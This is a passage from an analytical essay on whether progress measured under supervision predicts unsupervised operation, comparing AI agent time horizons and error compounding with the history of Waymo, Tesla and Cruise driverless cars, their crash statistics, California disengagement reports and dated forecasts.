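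Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar figure with a different method. Naam extrapolates METR's results to September 2026 using an index of scores on many benchmarks, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for that work. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares estimates for the same models. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the agents' success rates at every length. The 26.7 hours is also Naam's reconstruction rather than a METR measurement, but it would take a very large error to close a 33-fold gap.

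METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But within a year, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. To find out whether an agent can work unsupervised at a particular company, a developer would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of that company's own tasks than from the agent's time horizon.

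### Longer tasks or fewer failures

The same mathematics also has a more optimistic reading. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability q, and any wrong step ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. At 99% per step, that is 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. People who see accuracy scores level off near 100% may therefore conclude that progress has stalled while agents are becoming able to do much longer tasks.

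This is correct and consistent with the march of nines, because going from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step adds one nine. The optimist and Karpathy describe the same improvement but hope to get different things from it. A developer can use a tenfold drop in errors to give the agent tasks ten times as long, which it will still fail half the time. If the developer instead keeps the tasks the same length, the agent goes from failing half the time to failing about 7% of the time. Time horizons at 50% success measure the first kind of improvement, but replacing a supervisor requires the second. A company that keeps assigning longer tasks can therefore have rapidly improving agents and still need people to check the results.

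Supervision has a large effect on long tasks because errors compound. An agent that does 100 steps at 99% accuracy each completes the whole task 37% of the time. If a person checks every step and catches 90% of the errors before they matter, success rises to 90%. To match that without the person, the agent must cut its error rate per step to a tenth or learn to find and repair its own mistakes. The calculation treats every uncaught error as fatal, so self-correction would help a great deal. Ord suggested in 2025 that the half-life pattern was a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

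How long the jump takes depends on how quickly errors are falling. Under the half-life model, replacing a supervisor who catches 99% of errors requires a hundredfold improvement, or 6.6 doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take two years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that Tesla's driving system was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, the same jump would take 11 years. A late jump of this size could therefore seem a much bigger obstacle to people who build cars than to people who build agents.

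### Agents that fail on the same tasks every time

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed at random half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. The second kind of agent is much easier to use without a supervisor, as long as someone can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Real agents are somewhere in between. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time. If attempts were independent and human time alone determined the chance of success, about 60% would have. Much of what looks like random failure in a time horizon therefore comes from differences between tasks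 that take people equally long.

This is a problem for the simplest reading of Ord's model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of any task. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average failure rate will appear to decline on longer tasks, even if each task has a constant rate. Ord raised this possibility in the original paper. It would mean that the short 99% horizons in the table describe a mixture of tasks, and that an agent could be far more reliable on tasks that suit it.

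A developer could then give an agent an operating domain, as car companies do, and let it work alone only on the kinds of task it always completes. But six successes in a row are weak evidence that it always succeeds. By the calculation RAND used for cars, six successes rule out only success rates below about 61%, at 95% confidence. Repeating one task would give a more precise success rate for that task but reveal little about other tasks of the same kind, so the developer needs to test many different ones.

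Better models don't automatically strike a better balance between handling long tasks and being reliable on short ones. In Hamilton's analysis, the overall failure rate fell as models improved over the years, but k changed little. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because it had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, yet its k was similar to other models'. This puzzled Ord, who suspected there was too little data to measure k well for any one model. Two agents with the same 50% horizon could therefore differ widely in how often they fail on a ten-minute job, and a buyer who knows only the 50% figure can't tell which needs a supervisor.

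## In what sense the move to driverless vehicles was discontinuous

A quantity changes discontinuously when it leaps instead of rising bit by bit. When a company takes the driver out of a car, at least five things could leap:

- the reliability required, meaning how rarely the car may make a dangerous error
- the design of the system
- legal responsibility for a crash
- the evidence the company needs before it releases the car
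- the time the step takes, compared with the steps before it

A sudden change in one respect doesn't have to bring a sudden change in another. For example, responsibility can pass from a driver to a company all at once while the car's error rate keeps falling as slowly as before.

### From a faultless ride to 14 cities

In 2013, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving car project took Andrej Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto, California. The car drove for about 30 minutes on highways and city streets, and nobody had to intervene. Karpathy concluded that self-driving was "imminent", according to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved*. (In a later interview, which *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes at length, he dated the ride to "2014 or something like that".)

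A perfect half-hour ride is weak evidence. If the car covered 15 miles, the calculation RAND used for fatal crashes shows, at 95% confidence, only that it needed help less than once every five miles. A car that needed help every 50 miles on average would have given Karpathy a perfect ride about three times out of four.

Google started the project in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Reaching that ride took about four years, and opening a driverless service around Phoenix in 2020 took about seven more. The project, by then called Waymo, did not pass its first million driverless miles until early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Waymo's *From the road* (2026) and the company's safety data page give later totals.

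| Date | Waymo's driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million |

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. They had passed 500,000 by August 2026. That September, Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

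The step from a good demonstration to a car without a driver took more years than everything before it. But years are a crude measure of difficulty, and the project also changed its goal during that time by dropping a highway feature that relied on a driver.

The mileage is a poor measure too. It grew 127-fold in under three years, then only about doubled in the next nine months. That slowdown probably doesn't mean the cars stopped improving, because mileage also depends on how many cars Waymo builds and how many people want rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, even though it completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September.

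### How reliable the cars became

Waymo compares its driverless cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas. The latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts every crash of a given severity that involved a Waymo car in traffic, whether moving or stopped, and whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
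|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where 169 were expected. Those 88 include crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo.

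Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The methods have also passed peer review. The result has been stable across Waymo's updates, with 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million.

However, the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo would compare less favorably with only sober, attentive ones.

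These figures show that a fleet with no supervisors on board can have a serious crash rate about a twentieth of the human one. They do not show how reliable the cars had to be before Waymo removed its drivers, and nobody set a maximum crash rate that Waymo had to meet first.

A large fleet also encounters rare events regularly. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo's estimate that 127 million miles is more than 150 human driving lifetimes, or about 850,000 miles each. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would encounter a once-in-a-lifetime event nearly five times a week. With no driver on board, the cars have to handle nearly all of these events safely themselves.

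The cars had to be much more reliable once the driver left, because nobody remained inside to catch their errors. There is no sign that their actual reliability suddenly improved at that moment, so they must already have been good enough, or nearly so, the day before.

### What Waymo could know before release

On Waymo's benchmark, a human driver is in a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. An average human driver would probably have had none in a million miles, so Waymo's first million driverless miles couldn't show whether its cars were better or worse than people at avoiding them. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo's driverless fleet didn't reach the 275 million miles that RAND calculated were needed until around the middle of 2026, about six years after the service opened in Phoenix.

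Waymo had to decide on other grounds whether its cars were ready. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it changes safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. They cover whether the car meets its stated requirements, how well it performs where it will operate, whether engineers have dealt with the known risks, and whether monitoring would catch new ones. An internal steering committee and safety board then judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves room for argument about what is unreasonable. Waymo says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

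A company that sells driver assistance can count on the driver to catch many of the failures that its tests miss. Removing the driver therefore causes a jump in the evidence a developer needs to know whether the car is safe.

Federal law, though, doesn't require that leap. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterward. Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the data behind Tesla's certification the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). State rules can be stricter. In California, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox may charge for driverless rides but Tesla may not, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

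### Who answers for a crash

Tesla's customers remain legally responsible for their cars while they use its driver assistance, as Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* notes. The police can ticket a customer who speeds past a school. In October 2026, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) treats the complaint as a possible defect in an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petition's only evidence is three links to videos, and it may not lead to any action. But when there is no driver, speeding that would have been one person's traffic offense becomes a possible defect in every car that runs the same software.

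In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona, and investors had once valued it at $30 billion, according to *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. That August, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and its Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then halted driverless operation everywhere. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

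A driverless car's fallback is supposed to move the car out of traffic after a collision, but here that maneuver caused part of the harm. A person in the driver's seat would probably have known that someone was under the car, or at least have got out to look.

Crashes involving supervised cars draw a very different response. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports on Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, and Tesla still sells the product. This doesn't mean that Tesla's driver assistance was worse than Cruise's cars, since Tesla's customers drive vastly more miles and the count includes crashes regardless of who caused them. Cruise also damaged its own case by how it dealt with regulators after the crash. Still, a supervised system can keep operating through hundreds of serious crashes because each one has a driver who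 may be to blame.

Responsibility seems to have shifted more abruptly than anything else, although Level 3 cars show that it can also shift in stages. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, in Germany in 2022. It drove the car in freeway traffic at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 mph), and a later version reached 95 kilometers per hour. BMW introduced a similar feature for traffic jams in 2024. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes its system caused while driving, even though a person still had to be ready to take over.

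Neither feature led to driverless cars. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class launched in early 2026. Cost and weak demand, rather than an engineering problem, could explain that, since few people will pay thousands of euros to look away from the road in slow traffic. But Level 3, the middle step in the SAE levels, was largely missing from the market, and the companies that did remove the driver, including Waymo and Tesla, never sold a Level 3 car first.

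### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla spent years selling driver assistance to customers who had to supervise it. In June 2025, it began offering rides in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat ready to press a kill switch. It started removing these safety monitors on January 22, 2026, according to Motorhead, but the change took months. iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June the driverless service covered a wider part of the city with dozens of cars. In late August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

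Unsupervised miles then rose quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 in late July and more than a million on September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million. The number of cars is harder to establish. NHTSA describes the first Cybercab deployment as "a small number" of vehicles and estimates that its inquiry covers 1,000, but some of those may not have been carrying passengers yet.

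In July, Tesla's head of AI said that the driverless cars had had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Using federal reports, Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The statement and the count could both be true if none of the early crashes was serious enough to be "notable", which has no fixed meaning in crash reporting.

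Tesla's announced mileage suggests that its driverless cars are crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes are growing faster than miles. The driverless cars had nine crashes in roughly their first 400,000 miles, or about one every 44,000 miles, and 15 in the next 1.6 million, or about one every 107,000. With counts this small, the improvement could be partly luck.

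Removing the monitors didn't produce an obvious rise in crashes either. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles in the service's first months, when nearly all the cars had monitors. Without monitors, the average through September was about one every 83,000 miles. Perhaps the software had improved enough to make up for the missing monitor, or an employee in the passenger seat had never caught many errors. Tesla also chose which cars lost their monitors first and where those cars drove, so the two rates may not be comparable.

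Grzelewski writes that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing nearly four times as often as human drivers. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because robotaxi companies must report minor contact that most drivers would never report. On its data page, Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of human crashes causing only property damage go unreported.

The Cybercab's first two months look better in the crash details than in the total of eight reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, according to Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver.

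None of this shows how often Tesla's driverless cars will seriously hurt people. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, a human driver would have about a one in three chance of a serious crash over 2 million miles. So Tesla could have no serious crashes at this stage and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

A bigger doubt is whether Tesla's cars drive without human help. Motorhead found five reports of crashes in which a remote worker was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote worker took control. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a crash with a remote worker driving.

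### Whether the car needs a different design

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how much of the system has to change before a car can operate without a driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* argues for cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, because each can work when another can't. It also recommends detailed maps and separate software that checks every path the driving software proposes against the laws of physics and traffic rules, and blocks any path that risks a collision.

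The checking software does a job that a human supervisor would otherwise do. A supervisor can grab the wheel if the car starts to turn into the wrong lane, while the software is meant to stop the turn before it begins. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, couldn't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale without such guardrails.

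Tesla relies on cameras and an end-to-end neural network. Its robotaxi fleet includes the Model Y, which it also sells to the public, and runs a modified version of the driver-assistance software in customers' cars. The Cybercab has a new body without the usual controls, but Tesla had removed safety monitors from other robotaxis before the Cybercab entered service.

A small driverless service is therefore possible without the full redesign that Waymo recommends. It is still unclear whether such a service could grow to Waymo's size with the same safety record, because Tesla has driven less than 1% as many driverless miles as Waymo. Any design also needs its own fallback, and Cruise's crash shows that this is hard to get right.

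### The "false summit" argument

Thirumalai published Waymo's lessons in August 2026. The last is that a company trying to reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance is climbing a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top because it hides the real one. Waymo says a car matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because driverless operation reveals situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

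Waymo doesn't give an example, but a supervisor who sees a delivery truck blocking the lane might take over early, so the car never reaches the point where it would have got stuck. Or a cyclist might make eye contact with the supervisor and ride on, but if the seat were empty, the cyclist would hesitate and so would the car. In both cases the log of the supervised trip shows no problem. Engineers who study only such logs will overestimate what the car can do.

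Simulation can hide problems in a similar way. If engineers replay recorded traffic, the other cars move as they did in the recording, even when the simulated car brakes hard in front of them. Waymo therefore simulates traffic that reacts, but real drivers may still behave differently from the engineers' models.

The argument is too strong if taken literally. Waymo couldn't collect driverless miles until it had removed its drivers, so it had to base its first removal on supervised miles, simulation and closed-course tests. Waymo still starts with people at the wheel in new markets. It planned to begin in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A more defensible claim is that supervised testing can make a car good enough for a cautious first release, but some problems will appear only afterward.

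On that reading, Tesla could follow the same path, since it too now has driverless cars to learn from. Waymo's separate claim that the system must be purpose-built for driverless operation would count against Tesla, but that claim is about design rather than what supervised miles reveal.

Waymo has a commercial interest in both claims. It runs a driverless taxi service and has a long head start in driverless miles, so counting only those miles would favor it over nearly every rival. Axios makes the same point about the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt. Thirumalai told Axios that the post was meant to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving.

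Tesla's case rests on the size of its customer fleet. Elon Musk says in Tesla's *TSLA* (2025), an earnings call transcript, that the company has millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars". If a neural network learns to drive well from those cars, Tesla wouldn't need to map each city or fit expensive sensors, and it could add more driverless cars in a day than Waymo has built in its history. The developers Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end systems. Axios concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight, but that advances in AI could still make a faster approach possible.

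Tesla's results so far refute the strongest version of the false summit argument, that improving driver assistance never leads to a driverless car. Some of Tesla's cars now carry passengers with nobody supervising from inside. Tesla reached a million driverless miles less than eight months after it began removing monitors, while Waymo took more than two years after opening in Phoenix. However, Tesla had the advantage of starting later, with better AI and a rival's example to learn from.

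The results don't support Musk's version either. A year after the earnings call, the software update had not arrived. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027. Experience from millions of supervised cars had led to a driverless service that had covered about 2 million miles, some of them with remote drivers available to rescue stuck cars. That experience was evidently useful, but it didn't make customers' cars driverless as soon as the first robotaxis worked.

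Neither company has published the evidence that would settle whether supervision hides situations that driverless vehicles later face. Waymo could list the problems it met in its first million driverless miles and show how many had already appeared in supervised driving. If nearly all had, supervision would have hidden very little. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but relies on statements from a company that benefits from it.

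### Slow progress or a jump

Someone could reasonably argue that the move was gradual, because the cars improved at a fairly steady rate from the first demonstrations onward and companies removed the driver once the cars were good enough. On this view, Waymo's long wait shows only that its cars needed a lot of improvement. The spread since 2020 also looks gradual, with new cities and larger service areas added over time. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

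This is probably right about the cars' performance, or at least nothing in the crash data contradicts it. It is also compatible with a late jump in difficulty, since engineers can make steady progress even when the last stage requires much more work.

The other changes seem less gradual. In an empty vehicle, the driving system is fully responsible for reaching a safe stop. A company can remove safety drivers from ten cars before it removes them from a thousand, but in each of those ten cars the fallback and the responsibility change completely. If each stage had been a natural extension of the last, one would also expect Level 3 cars to have filled the gap between driver assistance and robotaxis, but they haven't.

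Waymo's expansion also suggests that the company had to do much of the work only once. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on July 8, 2026, that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, three of the four were open to the public. Waymo had already tested in these cities, so the whole process took longer than eight weeks, but it didn't take the seven years between Karpathy's ride and the service in Phoenix. If the difficulty had come mainly from each city's streets, every new city should have taken nearly as long as the first.

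*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* suggests that engineers still do a lot of special work for every neighborhood, which would make expansion slow and expensive, but it acknowledges that this isn't definitely confirmed. Its other evidence is the long list of companies that gave up, including Uber, Lyft, Argo, Apple and Cruise. These exits show that the last step cost more than many investors would pay, not that it was impossible. The article's doubts about Waymo also date from when the company had about 2,000 cars, less than half its present fleet.

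Snow, freeways and rural roads may each require another long effort, but those are limits on the operating domain.

### The causes, in order of support

The cases support five causes of the jump, some much better than others:

1. **Nobody could catch the car's errors in time.** This raised the reliability required at every company, and mistakes at speed can kill. It best explains why a faultless ride in 2013 was so far from a service without drivers.
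2. **The car had to provide its own fallback.** Cruise's car caused further harm while trying to reach a safe place, and some of Tesla's cars needed remote drivers when they got stuck. Level 3 features avoided this requirement by keeping a person ready, and they stayed a small niche.
3. **Serious failures were too rare to count before release.** The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on the timetable is less so, because Waymo released its cars on the strength of other evidence.
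4. **The company became answerable for the whole fleet.** Cruise lost its permits after one crash and its handling of the aftermath. This made mistakes more expensive and probably made companies more cautious, but it can't explain why the cars weren't ready earlier.
5. **Supervision hid some of the difficult situations.** Waymo says so from long experience, and the mechanism makes sense, but it has published no count of such situations, and Tesla reached a small driverless service after years of supervised driving.

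## Whether progress under supervision predicts unsupervised operation

A measure taken under supervision predicts unsupervised operation if someone can use it to forecast when a company will remove the supervisor or how safe the system will be afterward. Forecasting safety requires knowing how errors in supervised driving relate to harm in driverless operation. Forecasting the date also requires a trend that continues and a known point on that trend where the system is good enough.

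### Disengagements in California

For years, the only standardized public measure of self-driving technology in the United States came from California, according to Claims Journal (2020). Starting in 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the rule excluded simulation, private roads, other states and anything below Level 3, so Tesla's driver assistance never appeared. It also excluded vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service could drop out of the count.

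The figures below come from Waymo (2019), Claims Journal (2018), *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, Inside Autonomous Vehicles, EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* and The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Each reporting year ends in November.

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
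|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | about 1,250 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | – |
| 2022 | 17,060 | about 95,900 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | no disengagements reported |

Early disengagement figures were a good guide to which companies would lead. In 2019, Brad Templeton wrote in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that only Waymo and Cruise had figures that suggested real capability, and that Zoox was catching up. In 2023, those three companies drove 99.9% of California's driverless test miles, although Zoox's share was tiny. Very low figures were also a warning sign. Apple's test cars drove about 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 and 142 in 2023, and Apple later gave up.

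High figures for miles per disengagement were much less informative. Cruise reported nine disengagements in 2022 and none in 2023, the year California suspended its driverless permits. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the service ended as a result. The count of disengagements could not have included this failure because nobody was in the driver's seat to take over.

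The trend didn't predict much either. Waymo's miles per disengagement grew more than fivefold between 2017 and 2020. Three more years of growth at that rate would have brought the figure to about 160,000 in 2023, more than nine times what Waymo reported. Yet Waymo went from reporting no miles without a safety driver in California in 2021 to driving 1.2 million in 2023, while its disengagement figure was well below the 2020 peak.

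### Why the count was weak

Companies chose where to test. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, attributed Waymo's fall in 2021 to a change in where it tested and said that "not all miles are equal". Waymo also blamed a new vehicle, according to *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. In its 2019 post, Waymo had already warned that disengagements would occur whenever it entered new territory or gave the car new skills, and called them "actually a good thing" in those cases because they exposed problems to fix.

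A company could improve its miles per disengagement by keeping to easy routes. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, said that the measure was pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Vogt had an interest in discrediting the measure, since Cruise then trailed Waymo on it, but later results support his complaint. AutoX, a much smaller company, ranked first in 2021 with a single disengagement. In 2023, Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement, ten times Waymo's figure, with only four disengagements and a smaller, less varied service area.

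Companies also decided what to report. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, and a simulation later shows the car would have stopped by itself. The Robot Report says some companies might report this as a disengagement and others might not. Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists or out of caution.

Even an accurate count of disengagements would be hard to convert into a safety forecast. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares the lowest disengagement rate it found for 2019, 76 per million miles, with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for US cars. The disengagement rate is 16 times the crash rate, but that doesn't make the car 16 times as dangerous as a human driver, because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash if no one had taken over. The paper considers setting a maximum disengagement rate based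 on the human crash rate, but objects that the data don't record road type and that the technology may change even within a year.

The DMV always said that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, but people used them that way. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the drop in Nuro's figure from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025 as a reason to doubt a robotaxi project with Uber and Lucid. In 2026 the DMV abolished disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction serious enough to stop the system from driving reliably.

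### What Tesla's owners recorded

Tesla's customers collected their own data on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver assistance, in the FSD Community Tracker. The tracker sorts disengagements by whether safety was at stake. Taking over to avoid running a red light counts as critical, while correcting a wrong lane does not. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how volunteers log each event on the car's screen during the trip.

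METR used the tracker in July 2025 to compare driving with other things AI can do. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, with equal miles on each. For example, a car that needs its driver every 90 miles drives for an average of two and a quarter hours between disengagements. METR then multiplied this time by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which gives the 50% time horizon if the failure rate is constant. The car's horizon would be a little over an hour and a half.

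METR estimated that Tesla's time horizon was doubling 0.6 times a year, or about once every 20 months. In software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons were doubling every two to six months.

The comparison is rough, though. METR notes that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. If they take it onto harder roads as they come to trust it, the tracker will understate how fast it is improving. Tesla was also probably far behind Waymo, which doesn't publish the data METR needed. And driving was the only domain in which METR measured real use. The others were all benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easier to improve on. Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from comparing tests with real use. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, so agents are improving quickly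 at some real work too.

The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the choice of data. Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk had cited the tracker as evidence of exponential progress, when the figure for city driving alone had gone from 21 to 40 miles per critical intervention. Roth's newer analysis, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, gives 395 miles per critical disengagement for a version Tesla released in May 2025, and 1,950 for the version 14 series as of June 2026. Between those two points the figure doubled about every six months, which is within METR's range for software. Roth's own trend line, which uses six points and gives the most weight to the latest, shows it doubling about once a year. An early release of version 14 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but that figure comes from only a handful of drives by early testers.

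Roth also forecasts when Tesla will match the distance Waymo averaged between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. According to Roth, that was about 30,000 city miles, which Roth converts to 48,000 miles on all roads. Tesla's figure was about a twenty-fifth of that in June 2026, so if it doubled every year, it would reach 48,000 miles around 2031.

But Waymo was running driverless cars in California in 2023 with a figure of about 17,000 miles, which contradicts the idea of a threshold at 30,000. Tesla began removing safety monitors in Austin in January 2026, five years before the forecast date. Roth's forecast could still be right, because it covers every road where Tesla's customers drive. However, nobody could have used the tracker to predict when the first driverless Teslas would appear, since Tesla could choose a few streets, a few cars and its own standard of safety.

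Crash figures from supervised driving are even less useful for forecasting safety. Roth cites Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles with its driver assistance on. At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, that is about 2,700 critical takeovers for every major crash. If one takeover in 100 prevented a major crash, the car would have one about every 190,000 miles without a driver. If only one in 1,000 did, it would have one about every 1.4 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is one airbag deployment about every 620,000 miles, so the car would crash about three times as often as people under the first assumption and about half as often under the second. Tesla's supervised record doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

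### Dated forecasts of driverless cars

People have forecast driverless cars from demonstrations, trends and hope. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that after he rode in one of Google's early cars, most car companies were promising fully driverless software in ordinary cars well before 2020. He also records a promise Elon Musk made to investors in 2019. In *Self driving car bets*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains a set of bets from 2016. Tesla's later targets in the table come from *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, Electrek, 2026) and *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

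| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and mid-2010s | Most car companies | Driverless software in ordinary cars well before 2020 | Did not happen |
| April 2016 | Paul Christiano | 60% chance of robotaxis in ten cities within seven years | Waymo reached ten cities about three years late |
| Before 2020 | Cruise | Large-scale robotaxi service by the end of 2019 | California first let Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour in August 2023 |
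| April 2019 | Elon Musk | A million cars by 2020 in which nobody needs to pay attention | Tesla's customers still had to supervise in late 2026 |
| July 2025 | Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market | 42% chance that Tesla would have a fully functioning robotaxi service in 2025 | Tesla began removing safety monitors on January 22, 2026 |
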